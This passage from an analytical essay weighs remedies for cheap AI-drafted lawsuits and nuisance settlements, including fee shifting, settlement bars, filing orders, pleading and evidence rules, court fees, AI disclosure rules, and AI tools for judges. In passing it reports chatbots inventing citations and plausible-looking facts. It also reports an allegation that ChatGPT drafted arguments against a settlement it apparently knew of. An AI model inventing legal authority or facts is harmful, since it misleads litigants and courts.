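These penalties weigh more heavily on lawyers than on pro se litigants. A lawyer has a licence, a reputation and usually an income to protect. A pro se litigant has no licence to lose, though a judge can still fine her, strike her filing or dismiss her case. The lawyer is also ordinarily the easiest person for a defendant to collect from, so the defendant loses that source of payment when a claimant replaces her lawyer with a chatbot.

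An invented citation is also poor evidence of whether a claim has merit. A worker whose employer did withhold her wages may rely on a chatbot that invents a precedent, and a shopper who never fell may file a complaint with only genuine citations. Mortgage lawyers already report seeing fewer invented cases and more real cases that borrowers have misread. As AI systems improve, courts will catch fewer weak claims by penalizing false citations.

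Some courts now require filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they have checked its output. In Miami-Dade County, the requirement covers both lawyers and self-represented litigants, according to Mohamed and Curran. Certification makes it easier to punish careless filers, but disclosure will probably become less useful. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, told Kaste that AI will soon be part of so much legal software that lawyers would have to label everything.

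### Poor claimants with good claims

The English rule is hardest on people with modest savings. A large company can absorb a $15,000 bill for the other side's legal fees, and a person with no assets will never pay it. But even a 10 percent chance of that bill may deter a family with $20,000 in savings from suing.

AI makes the rule less attractive to people with good claims. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, a claimant who goes on to judgment does better under the English rule than under the American rule only if her chance of winning exceeds

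d / (c + d),

where c is her continuation cost and d is the defence cost. When continuing cost her $10,000 and the defence cost $15,000, that threshold was 60 percent. At a continuation cost of $200, it is almost 99 percent. If litigating costs her almost nothing, the right to recover her costs is worth almost nothing too, but she still risks paying the company's.

The English rule would deter small claims most, as the British tribunal fees did. Suppose a person says she is owed $2,000 and could continue her case for $200. Under the American rule, continuing is worthwhile if she has at least a 10 percent chance of winning. Under the English rule, if the company would spend $15,000 on its defence, she needs a chance of about 88 percent. The rule would therefore keep out many of the sound small claims that AI had just made affordable. It could affect a large share of the new litigants, because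 most of the recent increase in pro se federal suits came from people who paid the court fee and so may have assets to lose.

Rosenberg and Shavell cautioned against treating their result as a recommendation. They expected the rule to affect many claims that are neither hopeless nor nearly certain, and thought it might increase litigation.

One response is one-way fee shifting, in which a losing defendant pays the claimant's legal costs but a losing claimant does not pay the defendant's. Wagener, in the *New York University Law Review*, discusses the version that applies to private antitrust suits in the United States. A one-way rule would help someone like Sichelman's musician, who had lost $45,000 and would have to spend $50,000 to recover it. If she had a 95 percent chance of winning, she would lose an average of $7,250 by suing under the American rule but gain an average of $40,250 under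 a one-way rule.

The usual objection, which Wagener quotes, is that such a rule may encourage baseless suits. In the running example it barely does, because a 3 percent chance of recovering $200 is worth only $6. The encouragement is stronger when lawyers bring the suits, as with website accessibility claims. The greater weakness is that no claimant risks having to pay the company's costs, so the company settles for $8,006, as it would with a claimant who was judgment-proof.

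Many laws therefore add an exception for the worst claims. In federal civil rights cases, a claimant who wins normally recovers her fees, while a defendant who wins recovers them only if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation (Hirsch and Sheehey, *Awarding Attorneys' Fees and Managing Fee Litigation*, 2005). Maryland's consumer protection law lets a judge order a claimant to pay the defendant's fees if she sued frivolously or in bad faith. England has used a one-way rule for most personal injury claims since 2013, but a claimant loses its protection against paying the defendant's costs if the court finds her fundamentally dishonest. That exception could apply to a shopper who invents a fall, provided the shop is willing to pay for evidence of the lie.

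## Screening, filing limits and automation in the courts

Fee shifting has little effect on a claimant who has no money or who withdraws before she owes any fees. Several other remedies don't depend on collecting from her. Some take away the defendant's power to settle, some make suing more expensive, and some let a judge end a weak case before the defendant has spent much on it.

### Taking away the power to settle

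A company that could bind itself never to pay for a weak claim would receive few of them. Ordinarily it can't, because once it has been sued, settling for $4,000 is cheaper than spending $8,000 to respond. *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem* (Kozel and Rosenberg, 2004) proposes that courts refuse to enforce any settlement of a lawsuit until someone has filed a motion asking the judge to rule on the merits. The paper calls this mandatory summary judgment, though a motion to dismiss would also count. The parties could settle as soon as the motion was filed, without waiting for a ruling.

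In the running example, the company would have to spend $8,000 on its response before it could pay the claimant anything. By then it would have no reason to pay, because she would drop the suit rather than spend $10,000 on a chance worth $600. She can foresee this, so she would not file. The two could still settle before she sues, but her demand letter would be worthless because the company would know she was bluffing.

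Kozel and Rosenberg consider whether the two sides could cheat by having the defendant file a deliberately feeble motion and then pay. Suppose a group of claimants can file for $5,000, and a proper motion would cost the defendant $10,000 but a feeble one only $2,500. If they secretly agree that the defendant will pay $7,000, the defendant saves $500 and the claimants clear $2,000. But no court would enforce the agreement. If a trial would cost the claimants $15,000 and the defendant $12,000, the defendant would file the feeble motion and then refuse to pay, since the claimants would not spend $15,000 to get at most $12,000. If a trial would cost the defendant $20,000, the claimants would break the agreement and demand up to $20,000. A defendant who foresees this files a proper motion. Kozel and Rosenberg concede that parties with a long-term interest in keeping their word might still honour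 secret deals.

The rule can backfire when the demand is small. Kozel and Rosenberg assume that defeating a claim costs the defendant less than losing by default. If the claimant asked for only $5,000, the company would lose less by defaulting than by spending $8,000 on a motion. Without the rule, the two sides would have settled for $2,500.

The rule also works poorly once AI makes suits cheap to continue. Suppose the company's $8,000 motion ends six in ten weak suits, and the claimant can continue for $200. After filing the motion, the company expects to spend an average of $2,800 more on its defence, so the two sides settle for about $1,900. The claimant clears $1,475, so she still sues. The company pays $9,900 in total, when it could have settled for $5,900 without the rule. Kozel and Rosenberg would not call this a nuisance-value settlement, because they reserve that term for claims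 that both sides know a court would readily dismiss.

The case for the rule is theoretical. Kozel and Rosenberg cite two studies of medical malpractice to show that meritless claims are common, but neither study tested the rule. One found that over 80 percent of the claims patients filed had no merit, though few victims of real malpractice filed a claim. The other found that 40 percent of meritless claims brought a payment, but some insurers may have paid because they were unsure who would win.

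Kozel and Rosenberg expect the rule to add little to the cost of sound claims, because lawyers usually investigate a case and often test it on motions before settling. That is less plausible for small disputes. If a worker sued an employer that owed her somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000, the two could not make an enforceable settlement until one of them had paid for a motion.

Rosenberg and Shavell's 2006 proposal, as Sichelman describes it, would let a defendant irrevocably bar settlement of a suit. Unless the defendant defaulted, the claimant would then have to withdraw or go on to judgment. She would withdraw if going on would cost more than she could expect to win. The proposal would avoid the problem with small demands, because a defendant facing a $5,000 demand could leave the option unused and settle.

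Sichelman objects that many suits that aren't worth taking to judgment have merit. The website that sold the musician's songs would bar settlement to avoid paying her anything. He also uses Shavell's own theory of deterrence against the proposal. Suppose an oil spill causes $10 million in damage, and there is a 40 percent chance that a jury would find the tanker's crew negligent. Under the theory, the owner should pay $4 million, ignoring legal costs. If a trial would cost the victims $15 million, they would never go to trial, so a $4 million settlement would be ideal. But if the owner could bar settlement, it would pay nothing.

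Both the proposal and this objection are weaker when continuing a lawsuit is cheap. A claimant who can continue for $200 would pursue a 3 percent chance of $20,000 even if the company barred settlement, so barring it would gain the company nothing. Someone owed $2,000 would also continue, so the company could no longer avoid paying her by barring settlement. Barring settlement would still hurt people whose claims need a trial or an expert witness.

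### Dismissing weak suits early

A judge can lower the cost of defence by ending a case before the defendant has to respond. When a claimant has a fee waiver, federal law requires the judge to dismiss the suit at any point if it is frivolous, malicious or legally deficient. Mohamed and Curran suggest that companies consider pointing out obvious defects to the judge. The company saves its $8,000 only if the judge dismisses the suit before the company's lawyers have done the work.

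To discourage filing, courts would have to screen out 89 percent of weak suits, the same share that a company would have to refuse to settle. That share would rise to about 95 percent if being able to continue a suit cheaply raised the settlement to $8,000. It would exceed 99 percent for claimants with fee waivers, who spend only about $14 each on printing and postage.

Judges are unlikely to reach those rates, because they can't catch a competently told lie at this stage. The screening also misses most of the new litigants, because they pay the filing fee. It may also hurt people who explain sound claims badly, because a judge can dismiss their case before the other side has answered.

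### Orders against repeat filers

Federal judges can require a person with a record of abusive suits to get permission before filing another. In *Shah v. Crain Communications*, decided in July 2026, Judge R. Gary Klausner imposed such an order on Vivek Shah, the Californian who sent companies demand letters with draft complaints attached. (He is not the Shah of Shah and Levy.)

According to Duane Morris, Klausner had to find that the plaintiff had notice and a chance to respond, that the record was adequate, that it showed frivolous or harassing conduct, and that the order was narrow. The plaintiff had filed seven nearly identical complaints against different companies in the seven months before he sued Crain. Several of his complaints closely copied other people's class actions. Klausner also noted that the plaintiff knew how to check, before visiting a website, whether it would transmit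 his data, so he could easily have avoided the injuries he alleged.

The order, which the plaintiff has appealed, covers only new digital privacy suits in one federal district. Pillsbury's *Federal Court Restricts Serial CIPA Plaintiff's Future Filings* points out that he can still send demand letters, start arbitrations, and sue in state court or another federal district. Duane Morris expects his new suits in the district to fall "perhaps to zero" and thinks his letters will be less threatening. Both firms advise companies that receive such demands.

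Klausner refused to make the plaintiff post a bond for Crain's costs, but said judges in the plaintiff's future privacy cases could require one. A bond would address the main weakness of fee shifting, because a winning defendant could collect from money the plaintiff had already set aside.

An order requiring a repeat filer to get court approval before suing again makes filing harder for that person and hardly affects anyone with a sound claim. But the order described in Daily Journal's *Federal judge bars repeat CIPA filer without court approval* (2026) came only after 30 lawsuits in five years. Most AI-flagged complaints come from people who do not appear to have sued before, so these orders cannot stop them.

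### Asking for more in the complaint

In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court began requiring federal complaints to state a plausible claim, largely to spare defendants the cost of discovery. Arbel compares this requirement to proof of work, which some cryptocurrencies use to make participants solve a difficult puzzle before the network trusts them. A person with a strong case will put effort into a detailed complaint because she expects to benefit later, while someone who plans to drop the suit has less reason to do so.

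AI undermines this test because it makes a detailed complaint cheap for both. Arbel adds that a chatbot may invent facts that make a claim look plausible, and that a careless claimant may leave them in. So far, though, good drafting does not seem to have been enough to prevent dismissal. *The New Pro Se* reports that judges dismissed AI-flagged complaints more often than others, although the timing of the cases may explain part of the difference.

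Arbel cites a 2017 study by William Hubbard, which found that the plausibility rule had little effect on filings except those by people without lawyers. Hubbard suggested that unsophisticated people may be poor judges of whether their facts entitle them to anything. If so, AI could help those with sound claims to include the facts a judge needs. Congress had also raised the pleading standard for certain securities suits in 1995, but specialised law firms bring many of those suits as class actions, so they are a poor guide to how someone with a chatbot would respond to a stricter standard.

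Claimants can't use AI to get around a requirement for evidence as easily as a requirement for detail, because a chatbot can't supply a doctor's sworn statement. In large cases over toxic substances, judges sometimes issue Lone Pine orders, which give claimants a deadline to produce preliminary evidence of injury and its cause. In one case, the plaintiffs had to describe their exposure under oath and provide sworn statements from doctors explaining which chemicals had caused each injury and on what scientific basis.

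Critics say that courts use these orders inconsistently and that they impose an unrealistic burden. Having to pay a doctor at the outset could also make a sound claim for a few thousand dollars not worth bringing. In a small case, a judge could ask for cheaper evidence, such as the unpaid invoice or a browser log of what a website transmitted. This would cost an honest claimant little, but someone who had invented the claim would have to forge it.

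### Fees and limits on filings

The court fee would have to rise by $3,575, to almost $4,000, to make the suit in the running example unprofitable, or by $7,575 if the suit were cheap to continue. Nobody owed $2,000 would pay that much to sue. There is strong evidence that fees reduce filings, but the prison and tribunal fees do not seem to have deterred mainly weak claims.

Arbel considers the reply that a person with a strong case could borrow against her expected award. He answers that many poor people have trouble borrowing, and that a person who unexpectedly loses a good case would still have to repay the loan.

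A fee of 20 percent of the amount demanded would charge someone owed $2,000 only $400, about what federal courts charge now. A weak claimant who demanded $20,000 would pay $4,000, as much as she would get in a settlement. But she could lower the fee by demanding less, because the settlement depends on what it would cost the defendant to respond. If she demanded only $9,000, she would pay $1,800, still settle for $4,000 and clear almost $2,200.

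A fee that rose with each suit a person filed would spare first-time claimants. It would fall mainly on high-volume plaintiffs, who might avoid it by suing through other people or companies.

Limits on the length and number of filings make defence less expensive. In the earlier example, a judge who disallowed the claimant's $50 discovery requests would bring the settlement back down from about $6,000 to $4,000. Federal rules already limit each party to 25 written questions unless the parties agree or the judge allows more.

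Arbel calls word limits crude because writing briefly takes a long time, and he notes that AI can easily shorten a document. Word limits are therefore useless for deterring suits, but an honest claimant can comply with almost no effort, and the limits leave the defendant's lawyers with less to read. A limit on the number of motions would better protect a defendant from someone who contests everything, as long as judges made exceptions when a case needed them.

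### Rules on the use of AI

Mohamed and Curran list several of the different rules courts have adopted on disclosing AI use. A rule in the federal courts of northern Texas requires filers who use generative AI to disclose it on the first page of a brief. Judge Nina Wang in Colorado wants every filer to certify that a person has reviewed any AI-drafted language and that the citations are real. Judge John Cronan in New York requires pro se litigants to certify that they have personally checked the facts and legal authorities in a filing.

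These rules barely change the cost of suing. Signing a certificate takes a minute, and checking a short complaint might take an evening. The company may save some money if fewer citations turn out to be false, but its response still costs thousands of dollars. A person with a sound claim can comply easily if she knows about the rule. Mohamed and Curran note that if she doesn't, the other side may be able to seek sanctions.

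It isn't clear whether court rules on AI deter anyone. Shah and Levy report that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI, yet the share of complaints with AI-generated text kept rising into 2026. Because the rules generally allow AI, this rise doesn't show that they failed. The number of sanctions for invented citations has also grown, but an increase in users could cause that even if each user had become more careful.

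Arbel considers disclosure hopeless because, like Patrice, he expects AI use to become routine. Some judges have told Arbel privately that they would rather ban generative AI. He thinks a ban would most harm people who can't afford a lawyer, because they are the people AI could help most.

### Making AI companies responsible

Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI could shift the cost of defence to the company whose chatbot drafted the filings. Nippon says that a woman settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). By Nippon's account, he told her that the release she had signed ruled that out, and she then turned to ChatGPT.

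Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon's allegation that a litigant used ChatGPT to draft 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. When the court refused to reopen her case, she allegedly used ChatGPT to bring a new one. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

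OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. According to the summary of the motion in Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026), it argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, not a person, and so can neither practise law nor have the knowledge needed to interfere with a contract. The case was still pending in October. Kalish points out that Illinois has had a law since 1917 against corporations providing legal services, which seems the obvious one to use. Nippon instead relied on an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals, so the ruling may depend on how broadly a court will interpret it.

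If defendants could recover their costs from AI companies, it would no longer matter whether a claimant was judgment-proof. A defendant that expected to get its $8,000 back would have no reason to pay a nuisance settlement. But AI companies facing such bills might stop drafting legal documents for the public. Someone owed $2,000 would then have to write her own complaint or hire a lawyer, which costs $3,405 in the running example. Arbel thought that rulings on unlicensed practice might lead AI companies to restrict their products, but doubted that this would relieve the courts much.

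A narrower duty, requiring AI companies to make their chatbots warn users about obstacles such as an existing settlement, might do less harm. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT had information about the settlement agreement and still drafted arguments for setting it aside. With a duty to warn, drafting would stay cheap, and people would be less likely to overestimate their chances and sue. But someone who wanted only a nuisance settlement could ignore the warning.

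At about the time Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a different bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and allow affected users to sue. The bill could help someone who lost a good claim by following a chatbot's advice, but it would not directly help a company in Nippon's position, because only users could sue under it.

### How courts narrow rights

Most of these remedies ration access to the courts. Arbel argues that judges and legislators have often responded to surges in litigation by adjusting rules that are supposedly about something else, which he calls legal thermostats. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court made it harder for workers to prove that an employer had retaliated against them for complaining about discrimination, partly out of concern that an easier test could encourage frivolous claims. Arbel also cites research by Bert Huang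 showing that a rise in administrative cases can lead judges to scrutinise civil appeals less closely.

Another of Arbel's examples is the requirement to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, before suing an employer for discrimination. He counts 474,220 complaints to the agency and 17,270 lawsuits between 2009 and mid-2017. By his figures, 3.6 percent of all complaints and about 4.9 percent of unresolved ones became lawsuits, though he gives 3.6 percent as the share of unresolved complaints. Neither percentage measures how many people the requirement deters, because many of those who didn't sue might have given up anyway.

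If AI brings many more suits, Arbel expects judges to tighten such rules further. People who can finally afford to sue would then have fewer rights to enforce. He also warns that politicians might use a surge in suits as an excuse to restrict plaintiffs they dislike. Because AI helps people meet pleading standards and get through agency procedures, judges would have to keep tightening the rules for them to have the same effect.

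Arbel considers four other strategies. One is to wait, since courts absorbed earlier legal technology without disaster, but he thinks they need the time before a surge to test AI tools. He rejects banning or labelling AI. A large increase in funding would address the shortage directly, but he thinks it is politically unrealistic. Even if the government gave the federal courts all of the roughly $2.7 billion spent on civil legal aid, their $9.4 billion budget would rise by less than 30 percent. He prefers the fourth strategy, using AI inside the courts.

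### AI inside the courts

Arbel proposes that court filing systems attach a neutral summary to every document and extract its key passages. Judges could also ask questions about a document in ordinary language, such as whether a brief mentions a meeting in Switzerland. He compares such a tool to a diligent lawyer "of middling ability" who is always on call. He does not want software to decide cases. A judge would have to check any answer that mattered.

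Faster reading would help judges keep up, but it would not by itself remove the reason to pay a nuisance settlement. The company in the running example has to spend $8,000 on its response before the judge has a motion to read. The company would save money only if the judge screened the complaint before it had to respond, or ruled quickly enough to spare it some of the later work.

Shah and Levy also want to increase the courts' capacity. Only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990. By their account, current guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with AI. They suggest relaxing that restriction, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or special triage procedures. If the lower courts are already too busy, Shah and Levy suggest creating a new court that would triage the simplest cases mostly with AI.

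Magistrate judges are federal judges who assist district judges. They can normally decide a whole civil case only if both sides agree, so a defendant who benefits from delay could refuse. Case durations have not changed, so they do not yet show an obvious need for their help, although pro se cases now generate far more work. Shah and Levy are particularly concerned about federal agencies, which may not be able to answer suits as cheaply as people can file them.

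A simpler procedure could reduce nuisance settlements without making it more expensive to sue. Suppose a low-cost court let the company send an employee instead of a lawyer, as many small-claims courts do, and this cut its total defence cost to $500. If continuing cost the weak claimant $200, the settlement would fall from $8,000 to $750. Someone owed $2,000 would still receive at least $1,800, because she could credibly threaten to go to judgment. This assumes that the court decides correctly and that neither side can easily move the case back to the more expensive system.

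### Error, due process and trust

Automated screening will stop some sound claims. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 claims are weak, and that a system stops 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the sound ones. It would stop 540 weak claims and 20 sound ones. Stopping that many weak claims is barely enough to make them unprofitable when they settle for $4,000, and not enough when they settle for $8,000. A stricter setting would stop more weak claims but probably also more sound ones. These mistakes would hurt people with small claims most, because an appeal could cost more than they are owed.

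Filers would also adapt, soon using chatbots to supply whatever phrases or kinds of detail the system rewarded. Arbel regards accuracy, bias and gaming as practical problems that courts can solve, but he has no test of a screening system to support this.

Due process generally requires that people know why they might lose and have a chance to respond. Klausner gave Vivek Shah both before restricting his suits. A system that rejected complaints before anyone had argued about them would not provide these protections unless it gave claimants reasons and let them ask a judge to review the decision. Those reviews would take up some of the time the system saved. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has examined whether people have a right to a human decision, and Arbel thinks keeping a judge involved mostly answers such concerns. Whether it does depends on whether a judge with hundreds of recommendations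 to approve reads them.

People may also distrust the results. In experiments by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, people saw human judges as fairer than artificial ones. The legal scholar Richard Re worries about judges using AI to write opinions even if they make the decisions themselves. He expects the opinions to become more uniform, judges to feel less responsible for them and the public to see them as boilerplate. Arbel replies that these dangers are much smaller when AI only summarises documents or catches errors.

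His strongest argument is that a higher fee or a stricter deadline is also a kind of algorithm, one that turns people away without considering their case at all. Courts that reject AI because it makes mistakes may therefore rely on rules that produce more of them. But this supports using AI only if it is more accurate than those rules, which courts would have to test.

### The remedies compared

In this table, a sound small claim means one for about $2,000 that the defendant plainly owes.

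| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Cost to a sound small claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforceable settlement before a merits motion | Power to settle | Theory only | High if the parties want to compromise after filing |
| Defendant's option to bar settlement | Power to settle | Theory only | High if going to judgment costs more than the claim is worth |
| Early dismissal of fee-waived suits | Defence cost | Effect on nuisance suits unknown | Low, unless the complaint is badly written |
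| Permission to file for repeat filers | One person's filing cost | One recent order; effect not yet known | Almost none |
| Stricter pleading rules | Filing cost and defence cost | Mainly affected people without lawyers | High without help, lower with AI |
| Early evidence of the claim | Filing cost, in a form AI does little to reduce | Used in toxic-injury cases, inconsistently | Low for an invoice, high for a doctor's statement |
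| Higher flat court fees | Filing cost | Strong evidence of fewer suits, weak evidence of better ones | High |
| Page and filing limits | Defence cost | Effect unknown | Low |
| AI disclosure and certification | Very little | Deterrent effect unknown | Low, unless the claimant does not know the rule |
| Liability for AI companies | Filing and continuation costs, or who pays for the defence | Nippon's case was undecided in October 2026 | High if chatbots stop drafting legal documents |
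| Simpler procedures for small cases | Defence cost and continuation cost | Untested in the form proposed for federal courts | Negative: suing becomes cheaper, with some risk of error |
| AI assistance for judges | Court capacity, and defence cost if rulings come sooner | Little evidence on accuracy or savings | Low if judges check the output |
| Fee shifting | What the claimant risks by going on | Mixed in Florida, little effect in Alaska | High for people with modest savings |
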